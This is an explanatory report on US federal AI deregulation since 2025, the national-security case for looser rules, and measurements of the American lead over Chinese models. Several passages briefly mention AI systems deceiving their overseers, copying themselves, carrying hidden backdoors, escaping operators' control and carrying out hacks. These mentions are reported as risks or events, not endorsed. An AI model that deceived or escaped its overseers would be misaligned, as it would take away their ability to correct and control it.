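# AI deregulation and computing investment in the name of national security

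## What federal oversight of AI existed, and what was removed in 2025?

Since January 2025 the United States government has withdrawn or resisted many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) and has pushed to build data centres quickly. President Donald Trump's administration defends both policies by arguing that national security depends on staying ahead of China. Critics reply that fewer people can now check what AI companies, and the government agencies that use their products, do with increasingly capable systems. Federal oversight of AI was already limited when Trump took office, and the main federal rules were less than fifteen months old.

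Oversight here means any duty to report on, test, license, audit or answer for an AI system, provided that someone other than the developer can check or enforce that duty. A developer's own promise to behave well does not count. Accountability means that a developer or user must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, as a surgeon answers to a medical board that can take away a licence. Deregulation means repealing, weakening, delaying or blocking oversight duties, including federal attempts to stop states from imposing them.

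Deployment risk is how likely an AI system is to cause harm in use, and how much, including when the company that built it uses it internally. For hospital software that reads scans, the risk depends on how often it errs, how serious the errors are, and how many patients' scans it reads. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the newest model behind a leading chatbot. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI.

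Congress has never passed a general licensing law for AI. In 2024, a company needed no federal permit or approval to train or sell a frontier model. Laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety still applied, but most AI-specific oversight came from presidential instructions, which a new president can cancel without Congress.

### Biden's order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and can bind private companies only where the president already has legal power over them. Biden relied for that power on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence.

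*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Developers of very large models would have to describe their current and planned training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data) and how they protected those runs against intruders. They would also have to report who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour and that a thief could copy. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster would have to report its location and total power.

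Biden set numerical thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. A computing cluster was covered if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

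Biden's order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models", which the law firm Paul, Weiss treats as the formal name for what most people call frontier AI. These models had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

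Developers also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that writes technical standards, was to produce guidance on how to run these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had conducted on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The requirement did not oblige companies to run the tests or give Commerce the power to refuse or delay a release.

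Other parts of the order were further from completion. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. He also asked officials to make safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, mandatory once the Department of Homeland Security had written them.

### What was in force by January 2025

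On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. This one-off survey was the reporting requirement in force. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent requirement (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. BIS would have kept the answers confidential. It had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

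The proposed reporting burden was small. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies crossed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS also acknowledged that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold, so most of the reports would have covered future models.

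BIS justified the oversight it proposed in 2024 on national-security grounds. It argued that manufacturers of military equipment were already using AI, and that the government needed to know whether the most capable models were reliable, whether a hostile power could disable or manipulate them, and what dangerous abilities their developers had found.

Pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before customers can use it, had a weaker legal basis. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and housed it within NIST. According to TechYes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*, the institute signed memorandums of understanding with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to new models and let it suggest improvements before release. No statute required the companies to give this access. The institute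 also published draft guidelines on managing AI risks in early 2025.

The strongest requirements applied to federal agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises them, issued memorandum M-24-10. According to Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, publish an inventory of its AI uses and follow minimum practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. Young, who signed the memorandum, explained in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* that it rested partly on Biden's order and partly on two statutes. The statutory basis mattered later because a president cannot revoke a statute.

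### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The revocation is one line in a list of 78 items in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". He gave no reason specific to AI and did not mention China or the reporting rules.

The revocation ended the instruction for Commerce to collect reports, which was the basis for BIS's proposal to require quarterly reporting. It did not change the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that delegates the act's information-gathering power to Commerce, so the department could still legally send another survey but no longer had a presidential order to do so. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that the revocation did not by itself undo what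 agencies had already done under Biden's order. M-24-10, for instance, stayed in effect.

Three days later, Trump addressed the remaining policies in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). This time he gave reasons specific to AI. He described the earlier policies as barriers to innovation, called for AI systems free of "ideological bias", and made it national policy to sustain American "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He did not name any company, model or project that the earlier rules had held back.

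In the order, Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Where agencies could not do so immediately, they were to grant every exemption the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

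### The rules for agencies' own use

On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, a memorandum with a very different tone. It told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed a widening gap in agencies' adoption of AI largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. This argument is more about efficient administration than about a foreign rival, although OMB also repeated the January order's language on dominance and national security.

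Most of the substance survived. *Memo 25-21* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, keeps the Chief AI Officers and the public inventories. It merges the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services.

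An agency that uses software to decide who receives housing assistance must test the software and complete a written impact assessment before relying on it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the software must review the assessment. While using the software, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it and keep it under human oversight. The agency must also give applicants a way to seek human review and appeal where appropriate, and give the public a way to comment. If it cannot meet these minimum practices, it must stop using the software.

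Agencies gained time and some flexibility. The old deadline had already passed when OMB gave them another 365 days, to April 2026. Small pilot projects are exempt, and the rules do not cover AI inside national security systems. A Chief AI Officer may also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Brookings found that OMB had also dropped some uses from its list of examples, including those in election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. However, agencies must now publish a summary of each waiver, which Brookings counts as a tightening.

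Brookings judged the continuity between the two administrations' memoranda more striking than the change, and the text of the memoranda supports that judgment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes the new approach as more flexible and more agency-driven. That approach has a weakness, because the official who promotes AI within an agency also grants the waivers, and the independent reviewer works for the same agency. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually in their inventories, citing as authority a 2022 statute and an order that Trump signed in December 2020.

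### A new name for the testing centre

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center has since changed its name again, to CAISSI. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint does not fit the institute well, because it worked through voluntary agreements and draft guidelines and had no power to limit anyone.

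The new name dropped the word "safety", and the agency's tasks shifted towards competition with other countries. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would assess foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and malign influence, and would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. For American models, it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This wording less clearly covers the third danger in Biden's definition, a model that deceives the people in charge of it, but does not exclude it.

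The centre stayed within NIST, and its main work was still testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change for these reasons, calling it a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

### The AI Action Plan

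The plan Trump ordered in January appeared on 23 July 2025 as "Winning the Race". According to CSET, it was written by Michael Kratsios, the White House science director; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. The national-security case is far more prominent in the plan than in the January orders. In an opening statement quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), Trump calls unchallenged technological dominance a "national security imperative".

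The plan recommends actions for agencies and repealed nothing by itself. Its recommendations on regulation cover much more than Biden's order. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House science office should ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and OMB should work with every agency to revise or repeal rules and guidance that do so unnecessarily. NIST should remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling AI risks.

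Two of the plan's instructions affect oversight that had real force. The first calls for a review of all investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, began under Biden, and of its final orders and consent decrees (binding settlements with companies), to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Unlike the quarterly reports that BIS had only proposed, those orders and settlements already bound companies.

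America's AI Action Plan also tells agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit grants where state rules might make the money less effective. It directs the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's own powers. The plan says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but in December 2025 Trump issued an order against state AI laws.

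America's AI Action Plan justified removing Biden's order by saying that it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and that AI was too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage". This is an objection to rules that might have followed the order. The objection is coherent, since reporting duties can be a first step towards licensing, and BIS expected the number of companies covered to grow. But it also implies that the onerous regime did not yet exist. For frontier developers, much of the "deregulation" of 2025 ended duties that were new or still in draft.

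Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres on the day of the plan's release, but the plan itself would add some requirements. The government would buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Institutions with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and the plan calls for enforcing this rule rather than relying on voluntary assurances.

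America's AI Action Plan warned that the most powerful AI systems may soon assist cyberattacks and weapons development, but it did not require developers to have them tested. Instead, it called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate those systems "in partnership with" their developers. Federal testing remained voluntary until an executive order in June 2026 brought back some government review.

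## How does the national-security argument for looser rules work?

Supporters of looser rules believe AI will determine which country is strongest, militarily and economically. They believe China is close behind, and that rules slow American developers down when the country has no time to lose. They conclude that rules meant to protect Americans can leave them less secure.

### The argument in officials' words

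Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument on 8 May 2025. At a committee hearing, transcribed in *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said that the leading country in AI "will shape the 21st century global order" and that America "has to beat China". He cited the early internet as evidence, arguing that in the 1990s Congress chose light regulation and temporarily barred new internet taxes, while Europe regulated heavily. The two economies were about the same size in 1993, and Cruz said the American one was more than 50 percent larger by 2025. He also said the country could not let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation or adoption.

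The comparison with Europe is weak evidence about AI rules. Cruz himself credited shale oil and gas, as well as technology, for America's faster growth. AI also raises a concern that web browsers did not raise in 1996, which is that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Vice President JD Vance had taken a similar line at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety", and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Much of the speech was about economics. Vance complained that restrictions favour established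 companies over start-ups, an objection that does not depend on competition with China.

On 27 January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, posted a response to the success of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same (quoted in Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). That overstates what the order did, since its reporting duties gave no one the power to stop a model's training or release. By June 2026 Sacks was warning that overregulation could erase a US lead of six to nine months, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

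Trump gave a short version of the argument on 21 September 2026, when he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and added that he would not "stifle Growth", according to *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026). He was responding to calls for more oversight after American AI models had carried out a series of hacks.

### What the companies asked for

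The administration asked for public comments before writing its AI Action Plan, and the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of them. Three leading developers all described a race with China but wanted different things from the government.

The submission from OpenAI (2025) comes closest to the officials' argument. It describes a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and an American lead that is "not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI argued that American states were helping China by passing AI laws, because those laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It counted 781 AI-related state bills proposed that year. The company asked the federal government to preempt, or override, state rules on the security of frontier models. In exchange, companies would share information and let federal agencies test models on a "purely voluntary"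 basis. A company that withdrew would presumably lose its protection from state law, but no regulator could penalise it for leaving.

Google also wanted preemption for frontier models. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and too little to the harm misguided rules do. It was more cautious about the government's own use of AI, and recommended keeping the existing risk-management guidelines for AI in national security.

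Anthropic (2025) endorsed American "dominance" too, and asked for faster permits and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. But it asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build up its capacity to test models. Anthropic wrote that developers like itself should be required to test for critical national-security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. Abiri counts Anthropic among the companies seeking regulatory relief, and quotes its call to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". In the submission, that sentence is about barriers to federal agencies' own use of AI, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted looser rules for developers.

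The companies disagreed most about exports, as Fortune (2025) noted. Biden's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the middle tier and a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one. Google said the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies. Export controls also regulate American businesses, so fear of China can justify adding rules as readily as removing them.

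### Three premises

Abiri calls the case for looser rules the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri says its supporters believe that "every month of additional speed is worth more to national security" than any risk that oversight could remove in the near term, and that they plan to win first and "tidy up later". Few supporters go that far. Vance objected to "excessive" regulation and Google to "misguided" regulation, and a person can want one rule repealed without thinking every rule is worthless. But anyone who wants to drop a rule for the sake of national security relies on some version of the three premises Abiri identifies.

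The durable-lead premise is that moving faster now produces an advantage that rivals cannot soon erase. Supporters cite the enormous cost of data centres, export controls that keep the best chips from China, and the difficulty of switching systems for customers. If China catches up within weeks, the United States has accepted extra risk for almost nothing. But Abiri concedes that even a one-year lead might justify that risk if the country used it for something decisive, such as securing its critical infrastructure or achieving a breakthrough in defence.

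The regulatory-drag premise is that oversight slows AI development enough to matter in competition with rivals. Abiri calls this the "Low Drag Assumption", a confusing name because supporters think the drag is high. Companies spend money on compliance instead of research, they wait for reviews, and founders and investors may move abroad. Repealing a rule saves time only if the rule causes delay. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules cause harmful drag, so the premise has to be checked rule by rule.

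The net-security premise is that winning the AI race adds more to a country's security than lightly governed deployment takes away. It draws on an old idea in international relations. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a large imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side need not fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. Supporters expect AI to create such an imbalance through better intelligence, cyber operations and military planning. If the premise is false, a country could win the race and still end up less safe because its own AI systems helped terrorists or escaped their operators' control.

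The argument assumes that the American lead over China is durable and that regulation slows developers, but these premises are harder to reconcile than they seem. If Sacks is right that the lead is six to nine months, a rule that delayed American developers by six weeks would use up roughly a sixth to a quarter of it, which makes delay look very harmful. But a rival could also erase a lead that short fairly soon. Supporters need China to be close enough for small delays to matter, yet far enough behind for the time saved to be useful.

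Abiri rejects all three premises, partly because measurements showed that Chinese models were catching up quickly. The article's title refers to the outcome Abiri expects, in which each country drops safeguards to get ahead of the others and all of them become more exposed to dangers that cross borders.

### A break-even test

A simple inequality combines the three premises. Dropping a rule pays only if

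m × v > Δr × L

Here m is the number of months gained by dropping the rule, and v is the security value of each month of extra lead. On the right side, Δr is the added probability of serious harm, and L is the size of that harm, measured in the same units as v. The regulatory-drag premise is that m is large enough to matter. The durable-lead premise supports a high v, since a month's lead adds little security if it soon disappears. The net-security premise is that the left side is larger than the right.

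Suppose, for illustration, that dropping a testing requirement saves a month and a half, so m = 1.5. Let one month of lead be worth one unit, so v = 1, and let the harm be as bad as losing 100 months of lead, so L = 100. The gain is 1.5 units, so the break-even value of Δr is 1.5 ÷ 100 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The country would gain on balance if dropping the requirement raised the chance of the harm from 2 percent to 3 percent, but it would lose if the chance rose to 4 percent.

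These numbers are invented, and the break-even point depends heavily on them. If the harm were ten times worse, it would fall to 0.15 percentage points. If each month of lead were worth five units, it would rise to 7.5 percentage points. Nobody has reliable estimates of v or L, and people who disagree about AI policy often disagree about these two quantities.

The test is still useful for judging particular rules. Biden's reporting requirement would have taken companies little time and could not delay a release, so m was close to zero. Repealing it would have been worthwhile only if the reports reduced risk by practically nothing. Supporters of repeal can reply, as the AI Action Plan did, that heavier rules would have followed, and Cruz said that Biden's order laid the groundwork for audits and certifications. Including that later delay in m requires forecasting what future governments would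 do.

The test's biggest omission is China's response. If China reacts to American deregulation by loosening its own rules or spending more, the United States loses some of the months it gained. If China makes up one month of the month and a half in the example, m falls to 0.5 and the break-even point drops to half a percentage point. Faster and less careful Chinese development could also raise the chance of an accident that harms Americans. Researchers have built formal models of such races. These effects would not occur if China's behaviour were fixed, as Sacks's remark about Biden's order assumes.

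The test also counts every month of lead equally, although the month in which a country reaches some decisive capability could be worth far more than the others. It weighs a small chance of catastrophe by its average harm, though a cautious government might reasonably give it more weight. And it leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as earlier medical advances or a rule's protection against discrimination.

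### When a policy becomes a matter of survival

Politicians often present the choice as a matter of survival, and rarely as a comparison of quantities. Scholars of international relations call it securitisation when leaders declare an issue a threat to survival in order to justify measures outside normal procedures. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the idea to AI and describes such a declaration as a "speech act" by which leaders try to change how the government may deal with the issue. A rule that legislators would ordinarily judge by its costs and benefits then starts to look like help for the enemy. Abiri sees this in the American debate, where leniency towards companies becomes "the only patriotic option".

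A threat can be securitised and still be real, as when a government warns of an actual invasion. Max explains that, in this theory, leaders succeed only if the people they address accept that the threat justifies exceptional measures.

Many members of Congress accept the idea of an AI race with China but not the claim that it requires fewer rules. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat at Cruz's hearing, said "I am all for winning" and then complained that Congress had failed to pass seven AI bills, including measures on technical standards. The House did vote in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters called necessary to beat China, but it did not become law.

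The public seems even less persuaded. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals, which varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

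People in the seven countries were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it put safety first than when it put innovation first. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and it held for AI in warfare as well as in policing and the workplace. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences.

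A Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted from 17 to 20 September 2026 found similar unease after the summer's hacking incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent said slowing AI development would be good.

Neither result shows whether Americans accept the security argument, because neither set of questions included a choice between safety rules and falling behind China. Some people who want AI to slow down might change their minds if they thought China would not slow down too. Still, if the public were convinced that national survival depended on speed, it would be unlikely to tell pollsters that slower is better. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), a column published that same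 month, called the administration and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules, and contrasted Trump's position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

### The security case for oversight

People who want more oversight also appeal to national security. They argue that if AI is powerful enough to decide the balance between nations, a government should want to know what it can do before the public starts using it. Anthropic gave two examples in its 2025 submission. The company's internal tests showed that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and voluntary exercises with the American and British government institutes confirmed this. DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the testers made their malicious purpose obvious. Platformer's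 *America crafts an AI action plan* compared how Anthropic raises such risks with this administration to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter.

Even the industry's safety body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), made a mild version of the case. The forum, whose members then included OpenAI, Google and Meta, told the White House that the country must manage risks to national security and public safety if it wants AI's benefits, and asked for investment in the science of testing.

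Some oversight could also protect the American lead. Anthropic pointed out that a rival who steals a frontier model gets the product of the chips that export controls were meant to deny it. A rule that forced developers to secure their models might slow them a little, but it could prevent a theft that suddenly erased the lead. For such a rule, m could be negative, because dropping the rule would shorten the expected lead.

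Abiri expects lightly governed AI to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term. Later, it could give small groups the knowledge to make biological weapons, and eventually companies racing each other could deploy systems that nobody can control. This last risk is the most speculative, though the hacks of 2026 made it harder to dismiss.

Supporters of looser rules reply that dangerous AI will exist whatever the United States does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within two to three years, but also that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. This is a strong objection to a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one to a test that takes a few weeks or a duty to report a break-in.

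Officials also argue that existing law is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators liable for what they build. He opposed the liability exemption that he said the companies wanted. Former president Barack Obama answered that "that's not how we treat airlines or drug companies", according to Johnson. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a company might not have enough money to pay for the largest harms.

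Google's position has changed the most. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) cited recent advances in AI's cyber and biological capabilities and proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier models, under federal supervision. Developers would have to undergo annual independent audits and attest before each major release that they had followed their published safety rules. Google still wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states, and the regulator's board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race".

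## Does oversight cost the United States its lead over China?

In most measurements from the second half of 2026, the best American AI models were three to seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The reporting rules that Trump revoked would have barely reduced that lead, but some heavier rules that researchers now propose could eliminate it.

### How large is the lead?

David Sacks's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead, which Moriarty reported in June 2026, is at the high end. Dario Amodei gave a less precise estimate on 30 November, writing that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", according to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

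Test scores suggest a shorter lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models from different years on one index. For each open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, by then led with 368.

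The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a Chinese company releases a better model. Any single figure for the lead therefore depends partly on the date it was calculated.

The lead looks longer in hacking, which matters directly to national security. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. Two of them performed like frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from the gap of six to ten months that AISI had found through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, using an index from the research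 group Epoch AI. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI judged that the gap was broadly unchanged.

Even when Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, the difference in ability at a given time can be large. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones, according to Chris McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The American and British testing centres then examined the model's hacking skills. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall,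 while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent. Each index has its own scale, so these figures form a trend only if they come from the same index. Raschka's two December scores differ by about 8 percent, which on that index amounts to three months.

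Abiri rejects the premise that the American lead is durable largely on the basis of older percentages. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, Stanford researchers found that the lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. But MMLU was becoming too easy, and models with similar scores on an easy exam may perform very differently on a hard one. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn against tracking the gap with one fixed set of tests, because every test reflects the era in which it was designed.

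Most of the newer figures compare open models with closed ones. This is currently a fairly good approximation of China against the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months on Epoch's general index, and 4.4 months when Mozilla measured how long a task models can complete. These comparisons exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the real American lead could be longer.

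Chinese companies have followed at roughly this distance for some time. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it appeared in January 2025, by Raschka's method, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The United States has kept its lead, but it has had each new ability to itself for only a few months, which weakens the premise that the lead is durable.

### How rivals catch up

The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion, according to Abiri. Chinese companies have still stayed close because matching an existing model costs less than being the first to build one. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. DeepSeek spent roughly $6 million on the training behind R1, compared with about $100 million for its American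 competitors, although Abiri accepts that the full cost of developing R1 was probably much higher.

A follower can also learn from the leader's own model. In distillation, a company sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A paying customer can do this without seeing the rival's weights. Theft gives a follower more than distillation does. A hacker stole details of OpenAI's internal AI work in 2023, and the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet the same year.

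If a developer publishes its model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. Chinese companies can download American models released this way, and American companies can now download Chinese ones, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and build on them.

Researchers also carry knowledge, and no confidentiality agreement covers everything an engineer learns about which experiments are worth trying. Abiri points out that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. That is weak evidence that knowledge is reaching China, however, because a researcher who studied in Beijing and works in California has brought expertise to the United States.

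Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants it to go more slowly. By the same reasoning, if American companies speed up, Chinese companies get better models to distil and better methods to steal, which offsets some of the months gained.

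### What could make a lead last

Chips are the best candidate for a barrier that protects the US lead. A chip factory, unlike software, cannot be downloaded, and China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the semiconductor supply chain, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. However, smugglers appear to have moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, based on trade data in the same issue. A country with more chips can also run more copies of a model at once, an advantage that comparisons between individual models do not measure.

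Reporting and testing rules do not reduce the United States' advantage in computing power. A company that has to tell the government about a dangerous capability still owns the same number of chips. Permits for data centres and power plants, however, do affect how much compute the country has.

A lead could also last longer if AI speeds up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

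Suppose an American company is four months ahead of its Chinese rival, and both improve by one unit of capability a month. Suppose also that a company whose models reach a certain threshold can use them to double its rate of improvement. The American company reaches the threshold first and gains eight units over the next four months, while its rival gains four and reaches the threshold. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled from four units to eight.

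So a short lead could become much more valuable without getting any longer, and Abiri's figures from 2024 cannot rule this out. The example assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, takes METR's findings as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, and concludes that companies should slow down or pause within six to twelve months. Someone who believes a lead could be decisive can therefore still want more oversight, if they fear the same AI that would provide the lead.

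### How much time do AI rules take?

An hour of paperwork, a month's delay before a release and a month without research are very different burdens. There are few good measurements of any of them for AI.

Paperwork is the least burdensome part of oversight. The quarterly reports Biden proposed would have taken about two months of one employee's time a year and would not have interrupted any research.

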